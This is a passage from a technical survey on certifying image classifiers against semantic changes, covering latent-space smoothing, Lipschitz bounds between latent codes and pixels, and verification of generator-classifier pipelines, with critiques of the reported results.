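The second certificate gives a number of concept flips that the smoothed classifier tolerates. The noise flips each concept independently with probability ρ, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label. Composition causes no problem here because flipping the same concept twice restores it, so flipping some concepts and then applying the noise is equivalent to applying a single pattern of flips to the original.

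If someone flips one concept, its value after noise differs from the original with probability 1 − ρ instead of ρ. Any outcome can therefore become at most (1 − ρ)/ρ times as likely. With ρ = 0.1 this factor is nine, so a label keeps its majority if fewer than one vote in eighteen, or 5.6%, went to other labels before the flip. For two flips the factor is 81 and the limit is 0.62%. For more flips, the proof lists the possible noise patterns and assumes that the wrong votes fall on those that the flips make most likely. This is the Neyman–Pearson argument of ordinary smoothing, applied to yes-or-no concepts.

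On CUB, almost no picture could be certified against even one flip. At ρ = 0.05, the average certified number of flips was 0.002 for the standard classifier and 0.001 for the bottleneck model. Both classifiers kept all their labels under smoothing, but this perfect accuracy is less impressive than it looks because, with 15 concepts, the noise flips none of them in 46% of samples. Without smoothing, one random flip changed the standard classifier's answer 42.7% of the time and the bottleneck model's 45.0%.

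The numbers were much higher on RIVAL-10. The standard classifier tolerated an average of 1.83 flips at ρ = 0.10 and 3.00 at ρ = 0.20, and the bottleneck model 1.82 and 3.08. After Zhang and colleagues added five dissimilar classes to the task, the averages at ρ = 0.10 fell to 0.95 and 0.97. Most of this drop probably comes from the statistical procedure, which divides its permitted error among all the classes, so adding classes widens the confidence bounds. With ten classes, 1,000 unanimous samples limit other votes to 0.60%, just low enough to certify two flips. With fifteen classes the bound is 0.64%, which can certify at most one flip.

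A further experiment shows that the average can be misleading. It compares the standard classifier with PixPNet, which classifies a picture by matching parts of it to learned examples, on 400 generated birds with ten concepts. As ρ rose from 0.05 to 0.30, the standard classifier's average tolerance rose from 0.0125 flips to 0.22, but the share of all pictures with a preserved label and a certificate for at least one flip rose only from 1.25% to 1.75%. The average grew because it covers only pictures that kept their label, and at ρ = 0.30 only 12.5% of all pictures did.

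### What a flip means

A certificate for three flips is informative only if the flips are visible in the image. Kulkarni and colleagues report that about 47% of interventions on their concept autoencoder succeeded. If the autoencoders of Zhang and colleagues are similar, some of the tolerance on RIVAL-10 may come from images that hardly changed. BigGAN also normally receives the class as a separate input, so a truck may still look like a truck however its listed attributes change.

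Bird species in CUB differ in features such as wing colour, and visibly changing one may produce a picture of another species. The label should then change too, so the tiny tolerance on CUB isn't clearly a fault in the classifiers.

The main theorem is also worded more broadly than its proof allows. As stated, it covers any list of concepts that differs from the original in at most a given number of present-or-absent states, but the proof covers only changes that swap the two numbers in a concept's pair. If the pair for "red breast" is (3.1, 0.4), the proof covers (0.4, 3.1) but not (0.4, 1.0). Both of these mean "absent", but g₂ may draw them differently.

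Attacks on the CUB classifiers ranked them differently from the Gaussian certificates. With a budget of 0.03 for changes to the latent code, the standard classifier kept 8% of its labels and the bottleneck model kept 23.5%. When the attack changed the concept values instead, the standard classifier kept 44% and the bottleneck model 41%. Smoothing raised all four figures by 8.5 to 14.5 percentage points. The budgets are probably limits on each coordinate, because a change with a total length of 0.03 would lie inside many of the certified radii. If so, these attacks don't test the certificates directly.

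Zhang and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck changes where a classifier is sensitive, without making it more robust in general. They don't claim guarantees beyond their setting, and warn that results may differ for real images the generator can't produce. They studied only bottlenecks added to an already trained network, and say that their tests don't replace attacks on pixels.

### From generated pictures to photographs

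Unlike a generated picture, a photograph doesn't come with a code, so one must first find a code whose picture resembles it. This step is called *inversion*. *Transforming the Latent Space of StyleGAN for Real Face Editing* (2021) inverts real faces before editing them. A common method searches for the code z* that makes g(z*) as close as possible to the photograph x.

The reconstruction g(z*) usually differs from x, by an amount that depends partly on the generator. *Hierarchical Semantic Regularization of Latent Spaces in StyleGANs* (2022) reports better reconstructions of real images after a change to StyleGAN's training. If a bird sits behind a twig that the generator can't reproduce, the reconstruction may omit the twig or slightly change the bird's markings. The certificate covers only the reconstruction and the pictures from nearby codes, so it doesn't determine the label that f gives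 to the photograph.

Ordinary pixel smoothing could close the gap between an image and its reconstruction only if its certified radius were larger than the reconstruction error. In a 256 by 256 colour image, an error of 0.05 per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives an L2 distance of about 22. The pixel certificates of Cohen and colleagues had L2 radii of around 1.

The classifier can also include inversion, so that the system inverts every photograph and then smooths over its code. The label then depends only on the code, so two photographs whose codes are less than R apart must receive the same label, even if both reconstructions are poor. However, that label may be right for the reconstruction but wrong for the photograph, and nothing limits how far a little snow or a new camera angle moves the code. The search for a code can also settle on different codes for nearly identical photographs.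 With radii as small as those on CUB, even a slight difference between these codes could exceed the certified radius.

### Synthesized radar views

The radar classifier in *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* avoids inversion because its generator takes the received picture as an input. The generator is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided here by the radar image and a chosen viewing angle. The system generates up to ten views of a vehicle from random angles, classifies each, and takes a majority vote. These are its measured accuracies, in per cent, under the strongest version of each attack shown:

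| Attack | No defence | Pixel noise, σ = 0.002 | Pixel noise, σ = 0.02 | Ten synthesized views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 99.5 | 20.0 | 94.7 |
| Pixel changes, one step (FGSM) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 20.1 | 94.4 |
| Pixel changes, many steps (PGD) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.6 | 94.2 |
| Three added radar reflections (OTSA) | 30.5 | 27.6 | 16.2 | 85.6 |

The gains under attack are very large, but the attacks targeted only the classifier, without accounting for the generator. Attacks designed with full knowledge of the defence, which are the most likely to break it, remain future work. The comparison with pixel noise also favours the new method. Pixel noise at σ = 0.02 cut accuracy on unattacked pictures to 20%, which suggests that the classifier had not been trained on noisy pictures. The gain on unattacked pictures is less certain, because the percentages fit 550 test pictures for the two defences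 and 495 for the attacks on the undefended classifier, while the dataset description gives 500.

A certificate would require a bound on how much a change in the received picture can alter the generated views. The vote would also need many more samples, because ten unanimous answers give a lower bound on p_A of only 0.501 at α = 0.001.

No published certificate seems to be based on smoothing over a diffusion model's edits. Certified smoothing methods that use diffusion models usually use them to remove noise. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) describes methods that add Gaussian noise to the pixels as usual, then remove it with a diffusion model before classifying the image. Their guarantees still cover only small pixel changes.

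In principle, the latent certificate could also use a diffusion model, because the smoothing proof still holds when g is random. Kulkarni and colleagues have already fitted their concept autoencoder to a diffusion model. The main obstacle may be computing time, since a certificate with 1,000 samples would require 1,000 complete runs of the generator for each picture.

### Certifying photographs without a generator

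In *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) avoid inversion by not using a generator. They certify classifiers based on CLIP, a model that turns pictures and texts into vectors of length one. CLIP gives a picture the label whose text vector is most similar to the picture's vector.

Two prompts define the change, for example "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". Their vectors span a plane, and the method rotates the part of the picture's vector that lies in this plane by an angle φ. It leaves the rest of the vector alone. The lead of one label over another then has the form

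A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

so one can calculate exactly where the label changes. In one example, the label remains "gyoza" for the first 77% of the way towards "triangular" and then becomes "samosa". The calculation needs no random samples and no training pictures of the change.

The certificate covers rotated vectors, but the encoder may give a real photograph of a triangular gyoza a different vector. Yang and colleagues therefore allow for a mismatch of size δ. This mismatch cannot change the label if the label's lead over each other label is larger than δ times the distance between the two labels' text vectors.

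That lead can never exceed the distance between the text vectors, so no certificate is possible when δ is 1 or more. Yang and colleagues define δ as a bound on the distance between the vectors of a matching picture and text, and a distance of 1 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.5. CLIP usually gives matching pictures and captions a similarity well below 0.5, so under this definition the bound would certify nothing for typical CLIP vectors. Yang and colleagues test a range of chosen values for δ rather than estimating it from real pictures.

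They compare their rotations with sequences of actual pictures. For each sequence, they measure the share of the path that keeps the original label and compare it with the share the certificate predicts. When text prompts set the end of the path, the average difference was between 0 and 9.6 percentage points for AI-generated sequences. For real photographs it was between 0 and 26.8 points, and was largest for aircraft seen from different viewpoints. They used CLIP to order the real photographs, so the test isn't independent of the model it evaluates. Some of the zeros may only mean that the label never changed on either path.

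## Using Lipschitz bounds to move a guarantee between latent space and pixels

Latent smoothing says little about a photograph unless something limits how far a change to the photograph can move its latent code. A Lipschitz constant is a limit of this kind. A network F has Lipschitz constant L if

‖F(a) − F(b)‖ ≤ L‖a − b‖ for all inputs a and b,

which means that it never stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of L. Strictly speaking, the constant is the smallest L for which this holds, and any larger number is an upper bound on it.

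The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. Common activation functions, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, have a constant of 1. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper bound for the whole network, but the survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) calls this bound overly pessimistic. If ten layers each have a constant of 2, the bound is 1,024, which the network reaches only if every layer stretches most in exactly the direction in which the previous layer's output changes.

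### Two conversions with the same formula

Suppose pixel smoothing certifies a classifier's label for every picture within distance R of the generated picture g(z). If the generator has Lipschitz constant L, changing the latent code z by r moves the picture by at most Lr. The certificate therefore covers every latent change smaller than R/L, since Lr is then less than R.

With R = 0.5 and L = 10, this is 0.05, or about 0.2% of the length of a typical 512-number code. It is this small partly because L describes the code and direction where the picture changes fastest. Most latent changes of length 0.05 would move the picture by much less than 0.5.

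A smaller L would help only up to a point, because the conversion restates the pixel certificate in latent units and never covers a picture that the certificate didn't already cover. If snowfall changes a picture by a distance of 39 in pixel space, a certificate with radius R = 0.5 doesn't cover the result, whatever L is.

For each corrupted CIFAR-10 picture, the best code in Wong and Kolter's learned set of corruptions generated a picture about 3.9 away from it, and the worst code they found generated one about 22.9 away. For at least one test picture, two generated pictures must therefore be about 19 apart, while their codes are at most 56 apart. The generator's L is then at least 0.34, so a pixel radius of 0.5 converts to a latent radius of at most 1.5, which is below the smallest radius Wong and Kolter aimed for, 2.7.

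The other conversion uses an encoder, which turns a picture x into a code E(x) that a classifier labels. If latent smoothing certifies the label for every code within R of E(x), and the encoder has Lipschitz constant L, a pixel change shorter than R/L can't move the code out of the certified region. The formula is the same, but L is now the encoder's constant and the certificate covers changes to the pixels. It covers snow or blur only if they barely change the pixel values.

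The generator's Lipschitz constant L does not limit how far a photograph's code can move when the photograph changes slightly. A generator that ignores one coordinate of its code may have a small L, but two codes that differ only in that coordinate produce the same picture, however far apart they are.

### Encoders that cannot stretch distances

*Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (Zeng, Su and Huang, 2021) uses the encoder conversion to make ordinary smoothing faster. Pixel smoothing runs the whole network on every noisy copy. Zeng and colleagues run the first part of the network once and add the noise to its output, so only the second part has to process the noisy copies. The "latent space" here is a hidden layer of the classifier, and no generator is involved.

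They built the first part, the encoder, from layers that give it a constant of 1:

- Orthogonal convolutions filter the picture without changing the length of any vector.
- An activation function called GroupSort sorts the values within small groups, which never moves two lists further apart.
- Where an ordinary network adds a block's input to its output, which could double a distance, the encoder takes a weighted average of the two.

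The proof only needs the encoder not to increase distances. Zeng and colleagues describe the encoder as preserving distances exactly, but GroupSort turns both (1, 2) and (2, 1) into the same pair, so some distances shrink. With L = 1, the latent radius is also the pixel radius. Zeng and colleagues show that a larger constant gains nothing, because an encoder with a constant of 10 is equivalent to multiplying the picture by 10 and then applying an encoder with a constant of 1.

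The table compares noise on the pixels with noise after the encoder, which contained 9 of the network's 18 layers for CIFAR-10 and 16 of 34 for ImageNet:

| Dataset | σ | Average radius, pixel noise | Average radius, latent noise | Accuracy, pixel noise (%) | Accuracy, latent noise (%) | Seconds per picture, pixel noise | Seconds per picture, latent noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.472 | 0.444 | 80.8 | 77.6 | 11.2 | 7.9 |
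| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.564 | 0.533 | 68.2 | 66.7 | 12.7 | 7.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.532 | 0.524 | 49.4 | 50.7 | 13.0 | 8.0 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.654 | 0.532 | 73.9 | 69.7 | 99.8 | 47.9 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 1.166 | 1.063 | 71.9 | 68.5 | 87.7 | 48.1 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 2.123 | 1.854 | 69.2 | 65.1 | 87.9 | 46.9 |

On CIFAR-10, the method saves 30% to 39% of the time and reduces the average radius by up to 6%. On ImageNet, it saves about half the time and reduces the average radius by 9% to 19%. The ImageNet radii look too large for both methods. The certified accuracies that Cohen and colleagues reported imply an average radius of at most about 1.8 for their classifiers, so the two groups may have scaled the pixel values differently. The comparison between the columns should still be fair.

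Adding noise at a hidden layer saves time because fewer layers have to be run, even though the hidden layer in the CIFAR-10 experiment has 32,768 numbers, over ten times as many as the picture. Moving the noise deeper saves more time but lowers accuracy. With 13 of 18 layers in the encoder and σ = 0.50, certification took 5.8 seconds, but the average radius fell to 0.485 and accuracy to 62.1%. Even without noise, this network was only 79.4% accurate, compared with 93.2% when the encoder had a single layer. Zeng and colleagues suggest that deep orthogonal networks are hard to train and can represent fewer functions.

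### Provable bounds for generators

An existing generator's Lipschitz constant was not set by design, so it has to be bounded. *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2021) bounds it over a small box of latent codes. Within the box, the constant equals the largest norm of the Jacobian of the pixels with respect to the code. The box contains infinitely many codes, so the method calculates with whole sets of values, called *zonotopes*. A zonotope is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding any fraction of each of several line segments.

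1. The method pushes the box through the generator and finds, for each layer, a zonotope that contains every value the layer can take. Linear layers turn one zonotope into another exactly. At an activation function, the method encloses the curve in the smallest parallelogram with vertical sides, and the parallelogram's height adds some slack.
2. These ranges limit the slopes of the activation functions. A ReLU has slope 1 if its input is always positive and 0 if it is always negative. Otherwise the method allows any slope from 0 to 1.
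3. It then runs backpropagation, the usual procedure for computing derivatives, on zonotopes instead of single vectors. The result contains every product of a permitted vector with the transposed Jacobian.
4. Finally, it bounds the largest norm in that last zonotope. Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, but Jordan and Dimakis prove that a slightly looser version takes time proportional to the size of the zonotope's description.

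Every approximation overestimates, so the result is a true upper bound. Latent changes are measured by their largest coordinate, and image changes by the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

The generators were small. The simplest one turned 20 numbers into an MNIST digit through hidden layers of 200 and 400 units. The test also included DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, with 100 inputs and four layers. No bound took much more than ten seconds to compute.

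When each coordinate could move by up to 0.05, the average Lipschitz bound for the simplest generator was 681. Fast-Lip, the only earlier method that could handle such networks, gave 6,300. For DCGAN on MNIST, the bound was 434,000, compared with 22.4 million from Fast-Lip.

The first bound is informative. Multiplying 681 by 0.05 gives a total change of at most 34 over 784 pixels, or an average of about 0.04 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The DCGAN bound allows a total change of 21,700, but no two pictures on that network's output scale can differ by more than 1,568. On CIFAR-10 the DCGAN bound is also far above the largest possible difference. A bound twenty or even fifty times tighter than Fast-Lip's is therefore not guaranteed to be useful.

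Even with the good bound, a pixel radius of 0.5 covers latent changes of only 0.5/681, or about 0.0007, in each coordinate. The latent radius is this small partly because of the choice of norms. With 20 latent coordinates and 784 pixels, the Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm could be up to 125 times smaller.

Jordan and Dimakis could compare their bounds with those of an exact solver only on a toy classifier with two inputs and six hidden layers of 100 units. For boxes of radius 0.01, their average bound was 298, 14% above the solver's average of 262. At radius 0.1, the difference was at least 36%. It is unknown how loose the bounds for the generators are.

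### Estimates from sampled gradients

It is much easier to sample points near the input, compute the gradient at each and take the largest. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains that CLEVER, a method from 2018, does this and then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the largest gradient norm in the region. On the toy classifier, its estimates were close to the solver's values. On the smallest MNIST classifier that Jordan and Dimakis tested, CLEVER estimated 11.5. The provable bounds were 5,590 from their method and 2,940 from LipSDP, which is slower. The true value is therefore at most 2,940, but these figures don't show how far below that it lies, and neither would more samples.

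*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives an example in which sampling gradients greatly underestimates a network's Lipschitz constant. Suppose a network first rounds each pixel value to one of 255 levels, with very steep ramps between the levels to keep the function continuous. The rounding hardly affects its predictions. If the ramps take up a billionth of each step, 1,000 random versions of a CIFAR-10 picture have only about a 0.3% chance of including a single value on a ramp. Almost every run would find only zero gradients and report that the network is perfectly robust, although its true Lipschitz constant is enormous. An estimate of the constant therefore can't guarantee robustness.

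Underestimating L is dangerous because the certificate divides by it, so using half the true constant doubles the reported radius. GSmooth's sampled search for its largest Jacobian mismatch can also give an underestimate. So can software meant to compute a real bound. The power method, a common algorithm for finding the largest stretch of a weight matrix, approaches the answer from below, so stopping it early gives too small a value. Brau and colleagues describe one flawed certifier that approved 98.42% of MNIST test pictures at a radius of 1.58, even though nearly all had an adversarial example within that distance. Gram iteration approaches the answer from above, so stopping it early does not give too small a value.

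### Codes that are nearly Gaussian

In May 2026, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, applied the encoder conversion to a version of CLIP trained to resist attacks. They kept CLIP fixed and trained extra layers that turn its output into 128 numbers, arranged so that the codes of each class form a roughly Gaussian cloud. Their classifier fits a mean μ_i and a covariance Σ_i to each class, and gives a code z the label with the highest score

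−(z − μ_i)ᵀ Σ_i⁻¹ (z − μ_i) − log det Σ_i + 2 log π_i,

where π_i is the class's share of the data. Because the scores are quadratic, a short formula gives a radius around z within which the label can't change. For two equally common classes with identical round clouds, this is the exact distance to the plane halfway between the centres. If the centres are 4 apart, a code at one of them has a radius of 2.

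Dividing the latent radius by the encoder's Lipschitz constant L gives the pixel radius. The theorem's printed formula applies L to only one of the two terms in the denominator, which could nearly double the radius. This looks like a misprint, because the proof starts from the correct inequality.

Real codes are never exactly Gaussian. The theorem allows for this by comparing their true distribution P with the fitted mixture Q. If the KL divergence of P from Q is at most κ, then

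certified accuracy under P ≥ certified accuracy under Q − √(κ/2).

In the proof, the fitted scores determine a fixed set of codes that receive a certificate. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities of any set under P and Q differ by at most √(κ/2), so this bound applies to the certified set.

The allowance grows quickly with the divergence. It is 10 percentage points at a divergence of 0.02, and at 2 the theorem guarantees nothing. Small errors add up across 128 dimensions. If a class's fitted mean were off by a tenth of a standard deviation in every coordinate, the divergence would be 0.64 and the allowance 57 points. Emmanouilidis and colleagues don't report a divergence for their encoder. They report that every class passed a normality test based on skewness and tails, but passing puts no upper limit on the divergence.

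The correction also applies to a proportion of all pictures, not to the radius for any one picture. That radius follows from the scores and the encoder's constant, whatever the distribution of the codes. The theorem states the radius only for exactly Gaussian codes, but the proof of the radius doesn't use that assumption. The approximation matters for predicting how many pictures will receive a certificate, which researchers can also measure directly on a test set.

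The encoder's constant matters much more, and Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate it with CLEVER, so their certified accuracies are also estimates. On CIFAR-10 they report 84.5% at a pixel radius of 0.25, 78.2% at 0.5 and 40.5% at 1.0. The best earlier results in their comparison are 81.0%, 60.2% and 39.5%. On ImageNet they report 45.7% at radius 1.0, below the 67.0% of the best method that removes noise with a diffusion model, but their method took 2.7 minutes per image and the diffusion method took 36.5. All these radii are for small pixel changes, and Emmanouilidis and colleagues leave semantic transformations to future work.

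### Networks built with a known constant

The alternative is to fix the Lipschitz constant before training, as Zeng and colleagues did for their encoder. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to do this for a whole classifier. A penalty during training can push weight matrices towards orthogonality, though it rarely makes them exactly orthogonal. A formula can turn arbitrary parameters into a matrix that never lengthens a vector, or the training algorithm can take only steps that keep the matrices orthogonal.

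Such a classifier needs no noise or sampling. One run gives a score for each label, and the certified radius is the top score's lead over the next, divided by √2·L. Without a known L, a large lead does not guarantee robustness. In one example from the survey, an ordinary network's lead of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 picture disappeared after a pixel change of length 0.07, while a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same picture.

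Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this approach up to two billion parameters. Their best CIFAR-10 model, trained with additional generated pictures, classified 92.7% of unaltered pictures correctly and had a certified accuracy of 55.8% at radius 0.42. On ImageNet they reached a certified accuracy of 22.4% at radius 1.0, about half of what Emmanouilidis and colleagues report with an estimated constant. The pretrained encoder and an underestimated L may each account for some of that difference.

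Pretrained encoders are hard to use in this framework. Many of them are transformers, whose attention layers multiply the input by itself and so have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Researchers have designed attention layers with a finite constant, but according to Brau and colleagues, no transformer has yet been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

A generator's Lipschitz constant can also be set in advance, as *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) does for both the encoder and the decoder. The encoder's constant limits how far a small pixel change can move a photograph's latent code. A small constant for the decoder is less helpful for semantic transformations, because the codes must then be far apart to produce very different pictures. With L = 1, a snowfall that changes the picture by 39 requires a latent change of at least 39,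 and a pixel certificate of 0.5 still covers only latent changes of up to 0.5.

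## Exact and abstraction-based verification through a generator

A Lipschitz bound reduces a generator to a single number. A *verifier*, a program that proves properties of neural networks, can work with the generator's weights instead. Feeding the generator's output into the classifier makes one larger network, f(g(z, x)). For a fixed clean picture x, the verifier tries to prove that the label is the same for every latent code z in a chosen set.

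A verifier is *sound* if every property it proves is true, and *complete* if it can prove every true property, given enough time. Soundness alone is easy, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Many verifiers for large networks are sound but incomplete because they rely on an *abstraction*, which replaces the exact set of values that a layer can produce with a larger set of a simpler shape. If everything in the larger set leads to the right label, so does everything in the exact set. But if the proof fails, it may be because of a value in the larger set that the layer can never produce.

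### An autoencoder as the specification

Wu and colleagues define the permitted pictures with a conditional variational autoencoder, trained much as in Wong and Kolter's system but separately for each kind of change. The code has only eight numbers. The property to prove is

f(g(z, x)) = y for every z with ‖z‖ ≤ ρ,

where y is the correct label. Their verifier accepts only linear conditions on its input, so this set is presumably a box in which each coordinate lies between −ρ and ρ.

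The main difficulty is the generator's last layer. Verifiers can handle ReLU exactly because its graph consists of two straight lines, which they can treat as separate cases. Image generators usually end with a sigmoid, s(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), which turns any number into a brightness between 0 and 1. No finite set of straight lines reproduces this curve exactly, and the generator needs one sigmoid for every colour value, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 picture.

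The usual solution is to enclose the sigmoid curve between two straight lines. If v can range from 0 to 4, the lower line joins the ends of the curve, at heights 0.50 and 0.98. At v = 2 the line is at 0.74 while the sigmoid is at 0.88, so the abstraction allows a darker pixel than the generator can make. The verifier may then report a misclassified picture in which this pixel is 0.75, which is called a *spurious* counterexample because no code generates that picture.

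Wu and colleagues use spurious counterexamples to improve the abstraction:

1. They enclose every sigmoid between two lines and run a verifier called Marabou on the result.
2. If Marabou finds a proof, the property also holds for the real network, and the procedure ends.
3. If Marabou finds a counterexample, they check each sigmoid in it. If every value is correct, the counterexample is real, and the procedure ends.
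4. Otherwise, they add a tighter bound to some of the sigmoids with wrong values and return to Marabou.

In the example, the new lower bound has two straight parts, which meet on the curve at v = 2. This excludes the false value of 0.75 and tightens the bound elsewhere. At v = 1, the bound rises from 0.62 to 0.69, close to the true value of 0.73. Each new bound gives Marabou more cases to check, so the first round adds at most 30, and the limit doubles in each later round. Adding finer bounds to every sigmoid at the start worked less well. For the smallest MNIST networks, it proved an average radius of 0.137, compared with 0.157 for the gradual method.

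The procedure is sound, and each round rules out the counterexample that prompted it. Wu and colleagues don't prove that the rounds end, so the procedure isn't complete. In their experiments, they stopped it after 20 minutes.

### Digits, small photographs and fog

The table gives the number of pictures certified at three latent radii, out of the first 100 that each classifier labelled correctly:

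| Dataset | Change | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST | Contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST | Gaussian blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST | Scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST | Shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
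| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

Fog was the hardest of the CIFAR-10 changes and the slowest to verify, with average times of 34, 69 and 256 seconds at the three radii. An image not counted as verified may have a real counterexample, or its verification may have timed out.

These counts leave out every picture that the classifier already got wrong, so they are not certified accuracies. The omission probably matters most for CIFAR-10, where the classifier had only two convolutional layers with three filters each. The MNIST classifier had hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and its generator had a single hidden layer of 400.

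The radii also cover very little of what the generators can produce. The standardised codes follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. If the permitted set is a box, a random code falls inside it about once in 2,000 draws at ρ = 0.5, and far less often at the smaller radii. If the set is a ball, the probability is even lower. The set is centred on the prior network's mean, so the fog certificates cover slight variations on one typical fog for each picture, not the whole range from haze to dense fog.

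Refinement increased the provable radius modestly. For fog, with one pair of networks, the average radius was 0.219 with straight-line bounds alone, 0.273 when Marabou also split the ReLUs into cases, and 0.287 with refinement. Refinement raised the average time from 34 to 141 seconds.

A comparison of training methods shows why a proof can be worth this effort. Two MNIST classifiers had nearly the same accuracy on generated sheared digits, 78.7% and 79.5%. The first was trained with invariant risk minimization, which looks for features that predict the label equally well in different settings, and the second with adversarial training on pixel changes. At ρ = 0.1, Wu and colleagues could certify 37.0% of the first classifier's correctly labelled digits and 73.8% of the second's. Some of this gap may be because the first classifier is harder to verify rather than less robust. A third classifier,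 trained on the generator's own pictures, did best, with 96.5% accuracy and 86.6% of its digits certified.

### The shear benchmark

The developers of Marabou submitted the shear problem to VNN-COMP, a yearly contest for neural network verifiers. Each task joins the generator to an MNIST classifier, and the verifier must determine whether the label is correct for every code in a ball around the prior network's mean (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*).

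Other verifiers soon solved many of these tasks quickly. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), three tools proved the property for one digit in 2.3, 3.5 and 78.6 seconds. α,β-CROWN won the 2024 competition. It calculates linear bounds on a graphics processor and divides the problem into smaller cases where the bounds are too loose. It received the maximum possible total score, so no other tool scored higher on any of the twelve main benchmarks, including this one.

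Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the benchmark was still in the main track, with 72 tasks and an average time limit of five minutes. In another problem from the same contest, a generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier has to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance while five inputs vary within small ranges. The largest of these joined networks has 68 million parameters, compared with fewer than one million for the shear problem.

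### A change as a line segment

Even eight latent coordinates leave a verifier with a large space to cover. GCERT, which Yuan, Wang and Su (2023) present in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, reduces the problem to one dimension. As in LASSI, a change is a direction a in the latent space, and the altered pictures are

g(z + t·a), with t running from 0 to T.

LASSI computes the direction *a* from labelled examples of an attribute. GCERT finds directions without labels, using J, the Jacobian of the pixels with respect to the code. A small step v changes the picture by about Jv, so the squared length of the change is about vᵀJᵀJv. GCERT separates JᵀJ into a noise part and a simpler part that contains the main effects. It then takes the *singular vectors* of the simpler part, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how strongly they affect the picture.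 A StyleGAN generator for 256×256 face pictures had about 35 effective directions, while CIFAR-10 generators had two to four.

The remaining directions have almost no effect, and GCERT uses them to confine a change to one part of the picture. To close a person's eyes, for instance, it computes one Jacobian for the eye region and another for the rest of the picture. It then takes a direction that changes the eyes and projects it onto the directions that have almost no effect on the rest.

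Orthogonal directions, which Yuan and colleagues call independent, can still be entangled, as with LASSI. The Jacobian also describes only small steps from z, so a longer step in the same direction may begin to affect other features.

### Following the segment through the network

A segment is much easier to verify than a region. A linear layer keeps it straight. Along a straight piece, the input to each ReLU changes at a constant rate, so it can cross zero at most once. The verifier cuts the piece at each crossing and gets a chain of straight pieces that describes the layer's output exactly.

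Take a small network with two hidden ReLUs, whose inputs along the segment are 4t − 1 and 2 − 4t for t from 0 to 1. They cross zero at t = 0.25 and t = 0.5, which gives three pieces. Suppose that the lead of "stop sign" over the other label is

1 + ReLU(2 − 4t) − 0.5·ReLU(4t − 1).

At the ends of the pieces, where t is 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the lead is 3, 2, 0.5 and −0.5. It is linear in between, so these four calculations are enough to determine the label for every picture on either side of t = 0.75, with the lead positive below that point and negative above it.

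When the codes lie on a line segment, a layer of N ReLUs can cut each linear piece into at most N + 1, so L layers produce at most (N + 1)^L pieces. For two layers of 100 ReLUs, the limit is about 10,000. The number of pieces can still grow exponentially with depth, and the generator adds to the depth. For a region of codes, an exact verifier may have to consider every combination of active and inactive ReLUs, up to 2²⁰⁰ for the same two layers.

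The method needs a piecewise-linear generator, so Yuan and colleagues replaced the final sigmoid in some of their generators with two ReLUs that clip values to the range 0 to 1. This removes the problem that Wu and colleagues solved by refinement, but it requires retraining or rebuilding the generator.

*Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) had already followed such segments through a generator and a classifier. In one test, the segment joined the codes of a face and its mirror image, and the pictures in between showed the head turning. A second network detected 40 attributes, such as baldness. The two networks had nearly 100,000 neurons together, and the exact chain of pieces often exhausted the graphics processor's 12 GB of memory. The paper's verifier, ApproxLine, therefore replaces groups of short pieces with boxes that contain them, so it is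 still sound but no longer complete.

ApproxLine lost little precision. For 100 pairs of celebrity photographs, it took under 30 seconds to calculate the share of the segment on which the detected attributes stayed the same, with an average uncertainty below 0.2 percentage points. For one face, Mirman and colleagues proved that adding a moustache left 30 of the 40 attributes unchanged along the whole segment.

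Yuan and colleagues, discussing a later version called GenProve, object that this approach needs a picture of the finished change, which may not exist. They add that the intermediate pictures may also change in other ways, such as in apparent gender, or go beyond the intended range, so that a path to a 30° rotation passes through 90°. The first objection doesn't apply to the moustache test, which moved along an attribute direction computed from labelled faces. The other two are serious, and GCERT addresses them with a condition called continuity.

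### Is the generator really continuous?

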